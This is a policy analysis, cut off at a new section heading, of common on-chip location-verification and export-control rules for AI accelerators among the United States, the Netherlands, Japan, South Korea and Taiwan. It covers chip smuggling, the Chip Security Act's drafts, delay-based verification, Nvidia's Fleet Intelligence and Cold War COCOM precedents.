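# Common on-chip security and location-verification rules among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

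## Who makes AI accelerators, and what common rules would mean

AI accelerators are chips built for the parallel arithmetic used to train AI models and to run them once trained (inference). Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China since October 2022, but smugglers have carried large numbers of them there. Congress is therefore considering the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to check whether an accelerator is still in the country for which the government authorized it. This check, called location verification, is the most prominent example of an on-chip security requirement, a legal requirement that accelerators have, or be covered by, a mechanism against diversion or tampering.

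American firms design most of the world's advanced accelerators, but they cannot make them without suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those four states could harmonize their rules with the American ones, by adopting the same rules or equivalents, either by agreement or because Washington leaves them little choice. The changes each state would have to make depend on its place in the supply chain and on what the rules are meant to have in common.

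### From design to data centre

The Nvidia H200, a chip that appears by name in current US regulations, is a convenient one to follow. Nvidia's engineers lay out its circuits with specialized design software, a market in which the American firms Synopsys and Cadence lead. Nvidia also has American competitors. Google develops an accelerator of its own, the TPU, with the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, with the computing power of about 2 million H100s. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement.)

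The finished design goes to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds up the circuit layer by layer on silicon wafers. TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. TSMC now also produces in Arizona, so its share is not the same as Taiwan's. But it still makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

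TSMC in turn depends on other firms' machines. For the finest patterns it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects the circuit onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the latest EUV machines, and CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* treats it as the standard example of a chokepoint held by a non-American company. Lithography is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip. Japanese firms supply much of the equipment that coats, etches, cleans and tests wafers, along with materials such as photoresist, the light-sensitive film in which the pattern forms. In 2023 Japan's government decided to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, which indicates the breadth of the Japanese contribution, though not its market share.

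The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory does this with stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American firm Micron is the other large producer. US regulators judge an accelerator's power partly by its memory bandwidth. A rule on sales to China in the Federal Register (2026) sets a ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth and a separate ceiling on processing.

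TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package. The chip is then tested, which may take it through several countries, before companies such as Super Micro and Dell build it into servers. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder, while others buy through resellers, which are mostly small, operate all over the world and get their stock from a handful of large distributors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed this chain when he testified to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, saying that chips ended up in China by way of "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

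### The vocabulary of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover goods with both civilian and military applications, as well as purely commercial items, so "dual-use" is only a loose label for them.

The regulations distinguish three kinds of movement. An export ordinarily leaves the United States for another country. A re-export, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. An American firm that sells servers to a Malaysian cloud company exports them. If the cloud company then sells them to a buyer in China, it re-exports them, and if it sells them to another firm in Malaysia,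 it makes an in-country transfer. All three can require a licence. Many accelerators go from Taiwan to their buyers without passing through the United States. The United States claims authority over these through foreign direct product rules, which subject foreign-made goods to US licensing because their makers used American technology, software or equipment.

A licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction, and a control list describes in technical terms the goods that need one. There are also end-user controls, which apply to named buyers whom BIS places on its Entity List, and end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarizes an end-use control that BIS released on 16 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going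 to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to classify accelerators and count quantities of them. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The threshold of 12 million therefore equals about 750 H100s, the same figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

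Governments can also attach conditions to a licence. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register is a good illustration. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to send advanced accelerators to China. For chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200, it now considers applications case by case, provided that the exporter certifies several things:

- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, if only by sampling.
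- The buyer will screen its own customers, to keep out unauthorized remote users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers.

A duty to verify location could take the same form, as one more item for the exporter to certify.

### Three things that "common rules" can mean

Calls for common rules on chips can refer to quite different arrangements, and each arrangement needs a different group of states.

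A common technical requirement would apply to the chip itself. For instance, all five states would require that an accelerator be able to send a signed reply from which a distant server can work out roughly where it is. The United States could impose this almost alone on American designs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who points out that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary cryptographic key. The remaining work is largely software. Taiwan's cooperation would become necessary if a stricter requirement changed how TSMC makes or packages the chip. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to change very little, but they matter because a rival who wanted to build advanced accelerators without the feature would need Dutch and Japanese machines and, most likely, Korean memory.

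A common licence condition would place obligations on the seller without requiring changes to the chip. To get a licence, exporters in all five states would have to agree to verify chips' locations and report missing chips. Every state from which accelerators, or servers containing them, are shipped would need to take part. Taiwan matters most, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter as places from which a buyer might re-export. The United States already claims jurisdiction over many of these shipments, but Dutch or Taiwanese customs officers need grounds in their own domestic law to hold a shipment.

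Under shared enforcement, governments would pool inspections, customs data and the servers that verify location. The case for cooperation is strongest here because the evidence of a diversion usually lies in more than one country. Authorities in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 Nvidia B300 servers, 74 of which reached China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the suspects declared Japan as the destination. Comparing Japanese arrival records with the Taiwanese declarations might have exposed the lie early. Gaps in trade statistics are also visible only to someone with both countries' figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.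 Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons.

Inspections are also difficult. US prosecutors allege that people tied to Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that many of the servers then went to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the group allegedly used a hair dryer to peel labels off the real machines and stuck them on dummies to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. They recommend that inspectors confirm that equipment works, but American inspectors can do this abroad only with access to the building. BIS can fine a foreign firm on its own authority, but following chips from one foreign owner to the next requires company records and perhaps site visits, which Avellar and Grunewald think may be impractical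 without formal cooperation between governments. CSIS observes that no trusted network of verification servers exists yet and that building one would take considerable international coordination.

Several of the states whose cooperation matters most for enforcement are outside the group of five, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where chips tend to go missing. An agreement among the five would therefore cover the manufacture of accelerators much better than the places where they disappear.

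### Diversion, and the limits of one state's rule

Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer how smugglers usually get GPUs into China. A shell company or distributor legally imports the GPUs into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China, after which the shell company disappears.

The most careful public estimate of the total is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which concludes that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, discounted them for false or overstated allegations, and scaled the result up for undetected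 cases, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume that each seemed to trade, which gave a median of 700,000.

That rough agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate has two weaknesses. The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all diversion, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything between 10 and 80 per cent. The estimate also depends heavily on two cases. The raw total of alleged diversion is nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the Super Micro case and from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly held about 50,000 fewer GPUs than it had imported. According to The Korea Times, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled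 chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Other estimates differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China, which Tom's Hardware converts into 1.5 million GPUs or more, depending on the model.

Nvidia has long disputed that chip smuggling is a serious problem. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. In October 2026 a spokesperson put smuggling at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called it a drop in the bucket next to the computing power China already has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Two months later Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen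 Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports. His statement leaves open how much is smuggled, and Nvidia's percentage does not settle the question, since it covers only what has come before the courts. The comparison with China's own stock is also hard to sustain, because even the low end of Epoch's range would equal roughly a quarter of the computing power that China has imported legally or produced at home.

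The American response so far has mostly been unilateral. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to carry an unacceptable risk of diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can add more countries if smugglers move elsewhere. Nvidia now requires cloud providers outside the United States to run its location tool. Neither measure gives the United States access to another government's customs records or stops foreign suppliers from selling what American firms may not. A US official acknowledged the second limit after the first controls of October 2022, telling Reuters that the controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined.

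Other states may also resent a rule they had no part in making. CSIS warns that chips with built-in American enforcement features could push customers towards suppliers who seem more neutral. It compares the chips to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly out of concern about US control through its software. The analogy is imperfect because buyers of accelerators have fewer alternatives than buyers of aircraft, but it suggests that allies may object to a rule even if they share its purpose.

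Governments have tried to align their export and security rules many times since the early Cold War, with very uneven results. Four questions help to explain the differences. The first is who proposed the rule, since a state that helped to write a rule has more reason to keep it. The second is who could refuse. In some arrangements any member could block a change, while in others a state had no formal say. The third is what the consequences of refusing were, which have ranged from mild diplomatic friction to the loss of American technology or markets. The fourth is how well states enforced what they had agreed. This is often the hardest to establish, because governments publish their rules and the violations they catch, but nobody knows how many violations they miss.

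## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location tool

The Chip Security Act, the American rule that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might have to match, is still a draft. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1705, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. Lawmakers have since rewritten the bill several times, and most of the changes give the Commerce Department more time and discretion. Nvidia has announced its own location check for some foreign customers.

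### What the bill would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is the strictest version. It covers chips under entry 3A090 of the American control list (advanced accelerators), as well as computers that contain them and close equivalents. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a location-verification mechanism on every such product before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, without naming a technology, so the first requirement could not depend on future inventions.

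Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was not at its licensed location, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. BIS could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further mechanisms, including ways to check what kind of computation a chip is running (workload verification) and to alter how illegally acquired chips function. Commerce would then have two years to require any mechanism it judged appropriate.

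Later drafts spell out what counts as a mechanism. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill, lists four options:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. (The amendment calls these attestations, but they are certifications by a company and not cryptographic proofs.)
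- Signals between the chip and a trusted server.
- Any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

An exporter could therefore comply without any signal from the chip, if Commerce allowed it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the concern is reasonable given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Commerce could address it by requiring unannounced visits in its regulations.

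### How the text has loosened

Rehman also quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The table compares it with the Senate bill and the June amendment.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as this is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress |
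| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | At Commerce's discretion |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman estimates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. But the change in what the mechanism must do is probably more important than the delay. Under the Senate bill, an exporter who learned that a chip licensed for Malaysia was in Thailand would have to report it. The June amendment requires only a check that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern, which is a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Commerce Department adds. A fairly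 coarse location method can often provide that check.

The June amendment also covers fewer products, leaving out central processors, network switches and anything that its maker did not design or market for data centres. The study no longer has to examine workload verification or ways of altering illegally acquired chips. The amendment adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to the hardware for location verification. That wording does not ban such requirements or limit Commerce's other powers, and it may not reassure foreign customers who fear surveillance or remote shutdown.

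### What the drafts offer allies

The Senate bill opens with a non-binding statement that chip security mechanisms would help allies guard their hardware and might allow more partners to receive "streamlined and larger shipments". The June amendment omits this statement but calls for Commerce to report any recommendations for relaxing export controls on particular countries when the chips have these mechanisms. Neither text guarantees allies easier access in return for cooperation.

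Several clauses in the amendment would make the rule easier to apply abroad. Commerce could vary the mechanisms by region and by company, so a Japanese data centre might face lighter checks than a Malaysian one. Commerce would also have to explain how the rule works in countries whose laws protect private data or require companies to store it locally. The amendment would also allow statements from any "reliable" entity, which might let an allied firm vouch for its own chips, although the accompanying conditions refer only to American companies and their subsidiaries.

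Companies that make chips without designing them are exempt from the security requirements, so TSMC would not have to add anything. But Commerce could demand information for its records from anyone involved in manufacturing an exported chip, which seems to include TSMC. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so allies that adopted the same rule would accept checks on their data centres that American data centres would not face.

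A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the House's August 2025 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would have authorized Commerce to issue a foreign direct product rule for foreign accelerators, for reasons that included keeping American chips competitive. The United States could then have claimed jurisdiction over a rival Japanese or Korean accelerator that lacked location checks, partly for commercial reasons. The June 2026 amendment omits this power. It lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, but only after Commerce finds that its existing export-control powers have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips.

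None of these drafts would require Commerce to consult allied governments or to accept checks that allies carry out under their own laws. Allies would be copying a rule that the United States wrote for its own exporters.

### Verifying location by delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track accelerators, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer explains. Delay-based location verification instead uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It requires a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known location, and has four steps:

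1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key held in the device and sends back the signed reply.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server works out how far a signal could have travelled in that time and halves the distance, because the signal had to go there and back.

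The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old reply, and the signature shows which chip answered. If the reply takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies *d* ≤ *vt*/2.

Suppose an exporter has a licence for a data centre in Osaka, about 400 km from Tokyo, and a landmark server in Tokyo receives the chip's reply after 8 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 1,600 km there and back, and the chip is within 800 km of the server. Shanghai is about 1,760 km from Tokyo and Seoul about 1,160 km, so the chip cannot be in either city.

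However, microwave links are faster than fibre. They carry signals through the air at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the bound to 1,200 km. That still excludes Shanghai, but it includes Seoul, Vladivostok in Russia, and the easternmost corner of China's Jilin province, which is about 1,130 km from Tokyo. A verifier who wants a guarantee against a well-equipped smuggler has to use the larger bound, and in this case cannot quite rule out all of China.

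A closer server would solve this. A reply to an Osaka server within 2 milliseconds would place the chip within 300 km of it, in or near Japan, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The time the chip takes to sign the challenge also counts, and each additional millisecond adds 150 km to this limit. Proposals for the method therefore call for many servers close to data centres, especially near countries with a high risk of diversion.

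A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the traffic took an indirect route. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an operator could deliberately lengthen the route to obscure a chip's location. They also warn that private fibre and fast connections could make a chip seem closer than it is. This would mislead a verifier who assumed ordinary internet speeds to get a tighter estimate, but not one who assumed the speed of light in a vacuum, which no connection can exceed.

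The bound holds only if the chip's private key stays secret. Anyone who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could load it onto a computer in Osaka, which would then sign replies in the chip's name and answer quickly. The method also depends on the landmark servers being secure, because anyone who controlled one could falsify its timings.

Even when the method works properly, it cannot locate a chip that is in a crate, in a warehouse or disconnected from the network. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. Authorities could narrow this gap by registering each chip at export and setting a date by which it must first report in, so that a missing signal would prompt an inquiry. The rule would still have to allow for broken equipment, and the June amendment allows a reasonable time to verify or repair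 the mechanism.

The method also does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a Malaysian data centre, and every location check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses that problem.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a system with some of these functions, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 to help customers manage large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs an agent, a small program that sends readings from the GPUs (telemetry) to a service that Nvidia manages. Customers can then see where their GPUs are and whether they are working properly. The service also uses attestation, a cryptographic proof made with a key in the device, to check that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it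 is developing location verification based on communication delays with its own servers. This feature will reportedly appear first on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

Nvidia was initially reluctant to present its location tool as a defence against smuggling. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against diversion. Nvidia changed its position on 30 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. It will also continue to check shipments at customers' sites.

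Fleet Intelligence is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Nvidia. That shows the software works on a commercial scale, but those GPUs are a small part of the trade. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped by then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

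The new requirement is also narrower than the bill. It applies to neoclouds, but the shell companies that smugglers use may never install the chips. It covers only Nvidia's products. Nvidia sets the condition itself and profits from sales to the customers it monitors, so governments will learn only what it shares or can be compelled to disclose. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia would share information with the US government and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

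Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American partner of Nvidia with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new American rules were "vilifying an entire region". He speaks for only one firm, but his answer suggests that easier access for verified chips, an idea in the Senate bill, might persuade foreign customers to accept the tool.

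### Cost, effectiveness and the feasibility dispute

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of verifying chip exports, six of which concern location. They rate three as highly effective: on-site inspections, random requests to return particular chips, and delay-based verification. Remote video inspections and guided video tours get a medium rating, and checks of export documents get a low one. Delay-based verification is the only highly rated method they consider non-invasive. On-site inspections are invasive and require a lot of labour.

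The authors' high rating is a judgement about a method they classify as novel, and the only demonstration they describe on H100 chips was rudimentary. They do not suggest relying on it alone, and recommend using signals for continuous monitoring, video checks for corroboration, and visits only for risky exports or suspicious results.

They cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The annual range corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, figures that Transformer attributes to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded that signals were the cheapest of the methods the bill allows, according to Infobae. Even ten times the IAPS estimate would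 be small compared with Nvidia's revenue.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost BIS $12 million over 2026–2031, enough for ten additional staff. The office expects the bill's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year, but that mandate only covers supplying information. It leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms because exporters already need a licence, and the law treats any new requirement as a condition of getting one. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the bill would be cheap for industry.

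Industry groups have objected mainly on feasibility grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full technical review before it legislated. Other critics of the original 180-day deadline noted that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two or three years. The SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill again in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and possibly unworkable, Infobae reports.

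Supporters reply that the method needs new software but no new chip design. IAPS has estimated that deployment could take as little as six months. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could comply. Foster has an interest in saying so, and he acknowledged that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

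The later drafts meet much of the objection. They allow a year instead of the Senate bill's 180 days, accept audits in place of signals and do not require physical changes to chips. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds also makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible for its chips. It is less clear how well the checks would work against an operator trying to defeat them, or how quickly companies with less developed software could introduce them. Allied regulators would need evidence on both points before writing the same requirement into their own law.

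### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). Neither chamber has passed it as a separate bill. Its supporters want to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

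The scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling, gave the campaign momentum in November. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December lawmakers were circulating revised language from several chip bills, including the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

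On 4 December Congress was still considering the proposals. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. His estimate was not specific to the Chip Security Act. A Reuters report in The Standard says Nvidia's new requirement may address some of the lawmakers' concerns, which could weaken the case for legislation.

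Unless Congress passes the Chip Security Act, either in the defence bill or separately, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Foster, a Democrat, has announced a stricter proposal for next year, under which an advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

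## COCOM, the Cold War committee on exports to the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) was an informal body in Paris where the United States and its allies agreed which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. It operated from January 1950 until March 1994. The Netherlands was a founding member and Japan joined in 1953, while South Korea and Taiwan never belonged. No treaty obliged members to follow the committee's decisions, and members often disagreed over what to restrict. In the 1980s the United States and Japan made a separate arrangement on supercomputers, which is the closest precedent for common rules that apply to AI chips after they are sold.

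### How the committee worked

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, describes COCOM in detail. It relies partly on interviews because the committee kept its work secret. OTA doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Each government applied the committee's decisions through its own laws and punished its own firms for violations.

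COCOM kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with possible military uses. Members argued most about the industrial list. They agreed to embargo some of the goods on it, sell others only in limited quantities, and monitor how buyers used the rest.

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Poland could ask its government to seek a one-off exception. Delegates considered these requests every week and had to approve them unanimously, so any member could veto another's sale. Changes to the lists also needed unanimity, according to the CIA, so one member could keep an old item under control or stop the others from adding a new one. Under such a rule, the United States would need every member's consent to make location verification a common requirement.

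COCOM rarely vetoed requests. In 1977 it considered 1,087 and refused 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The committee refused none of the 419 requests that the United States made. The low refusal rate is partly misleading, because governments often kept difficult cases away from the committee. Britain, for instance, first raised its plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly with other governments. A member could also declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead despite an objection. A State Department official told OTA that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years.

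West German officials complained mostly about American delays. COCOM's normal deadline for a decision was 18 days, but the American review involved several departments and often took longer. Some foreign businessmen suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors. OTA did not establish this, but it considered the suspicion itself significant.

### The Battle Act and the China list

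American aid gave Washington considerable leverage at first. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for ending aid to any country that exported embargoed goods to communist states. In 1949 the United States had given Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion.

No president ever cut off aid under the Act. The law let the president continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and COCOM exceptions gave grounds to do so. The lack of sanctions therefore does not prove that allies complied. OTA could not tell whether the threat had deterred them or whether American officials had avoided a confrontation.

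The threat also weakened as Europe recovered. By 1955 American aid had fallen to about $2 billion, and Western Europe's trade with the East had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. The allies had meanwhile got the embargo list cut from 285 items in January 1952 to 170 in August 1954, after the fighting in Korea had stopped, according to an estimate that OTA reproduces.

The first open break was over China. During the Korean War the allies had set up a separate committee for China and North Korea, with stricter controls than those on the Soviet Union. Britain came to see this "China differential" as pointless, since China could get many of the goods through the Soviet Union. After negotiations failed, Britain announced in May 1957 that it would apply the Soviet list to China as well. Most other members, including Japan, soon did the same, and the stricter list fell out of use within the year. The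 United States kept its own embargo on China into the 1970s but did not punish the allies.

Britain's defection was decisive because it removed the other countries' reason for restricting sales. A Japanese or German firm that still refused to sell to China would only have lost the order to a British one. The same would happen if one major supplier abandoned a chip rule, unless the remaining suppliers made something the buyer could not get elsewhere.

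### The pipeline disputes

The United States sometimes worked outside COCOM. In November 1962 it persuaded NATO to stop sales of large-diameter steel pipe to the Soviet Union, which was building an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It chose NATO because it knew that Britain would not agree in COCOM. The United States had the most leverage over West Germany, which made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and Italy and Japan sold similar pipe. OTA concludes that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

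The allies were more willing to act together after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. According to the National Academies, the United States then persuaded them to stop granting exceptions. But the allies did not agree about the pipeline that was to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. President Reagan barred American firms from supplying equipment for it after Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981. European manufacturers could still make the turbines with technology licensed from General Electric, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American licences, even if they had already signed contracts. The foreign direct product rules that now apply to chips rest on a similar claim to jurisdiction.

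European governments objected that the United States was rewriting existing contracts while still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Britain and France ordered companies to deliver, and the United States responded by denying American goods to several of those companies. Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, cited the ban in refusing to supply seismic equipment that a French firm had ordered for the Soviet Union. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver because it found no basis in international law for American jurisdiction over the sale.

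Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than five months after extending them. Washington could hurt individual companies that needed American parts, but this was not enough to stop deliveries once the companies' own governments had ordered them.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines with controllers from the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg. The machines could shape large propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter, and COCOM's rules prohibited the sale. Toshiba Machine obtained a Japanese export licence by describing them as simpler models, so the other COCOM members had no chance to object. The suspects in Taiwan's case over Nvidia servers allegedly made a similar false declaration, naming Japan as the destination.

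An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in 1985, but Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. When the affair became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A 1988 trade law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It also excluded both parent companies from US government contracts, with some exceptions. The Senate had voted for a broader import ban, but American companies that depended on Toshiba's products lobbied against it.

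In 1987, before the American law passed, Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and began to hire more inspectors. The threat to Toshiba's American sales clearly had an effect, perhaps partly because Japan was being asked to enforce a rule it had already accepted, whereas the Europeans in 1982 had never agreed to the rule they defied. The harm done by the milling machines is harder to judge, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

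At a January 1988 meeting, COCOM's members agreed to tighten enforcement and shorten the list of controlled products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

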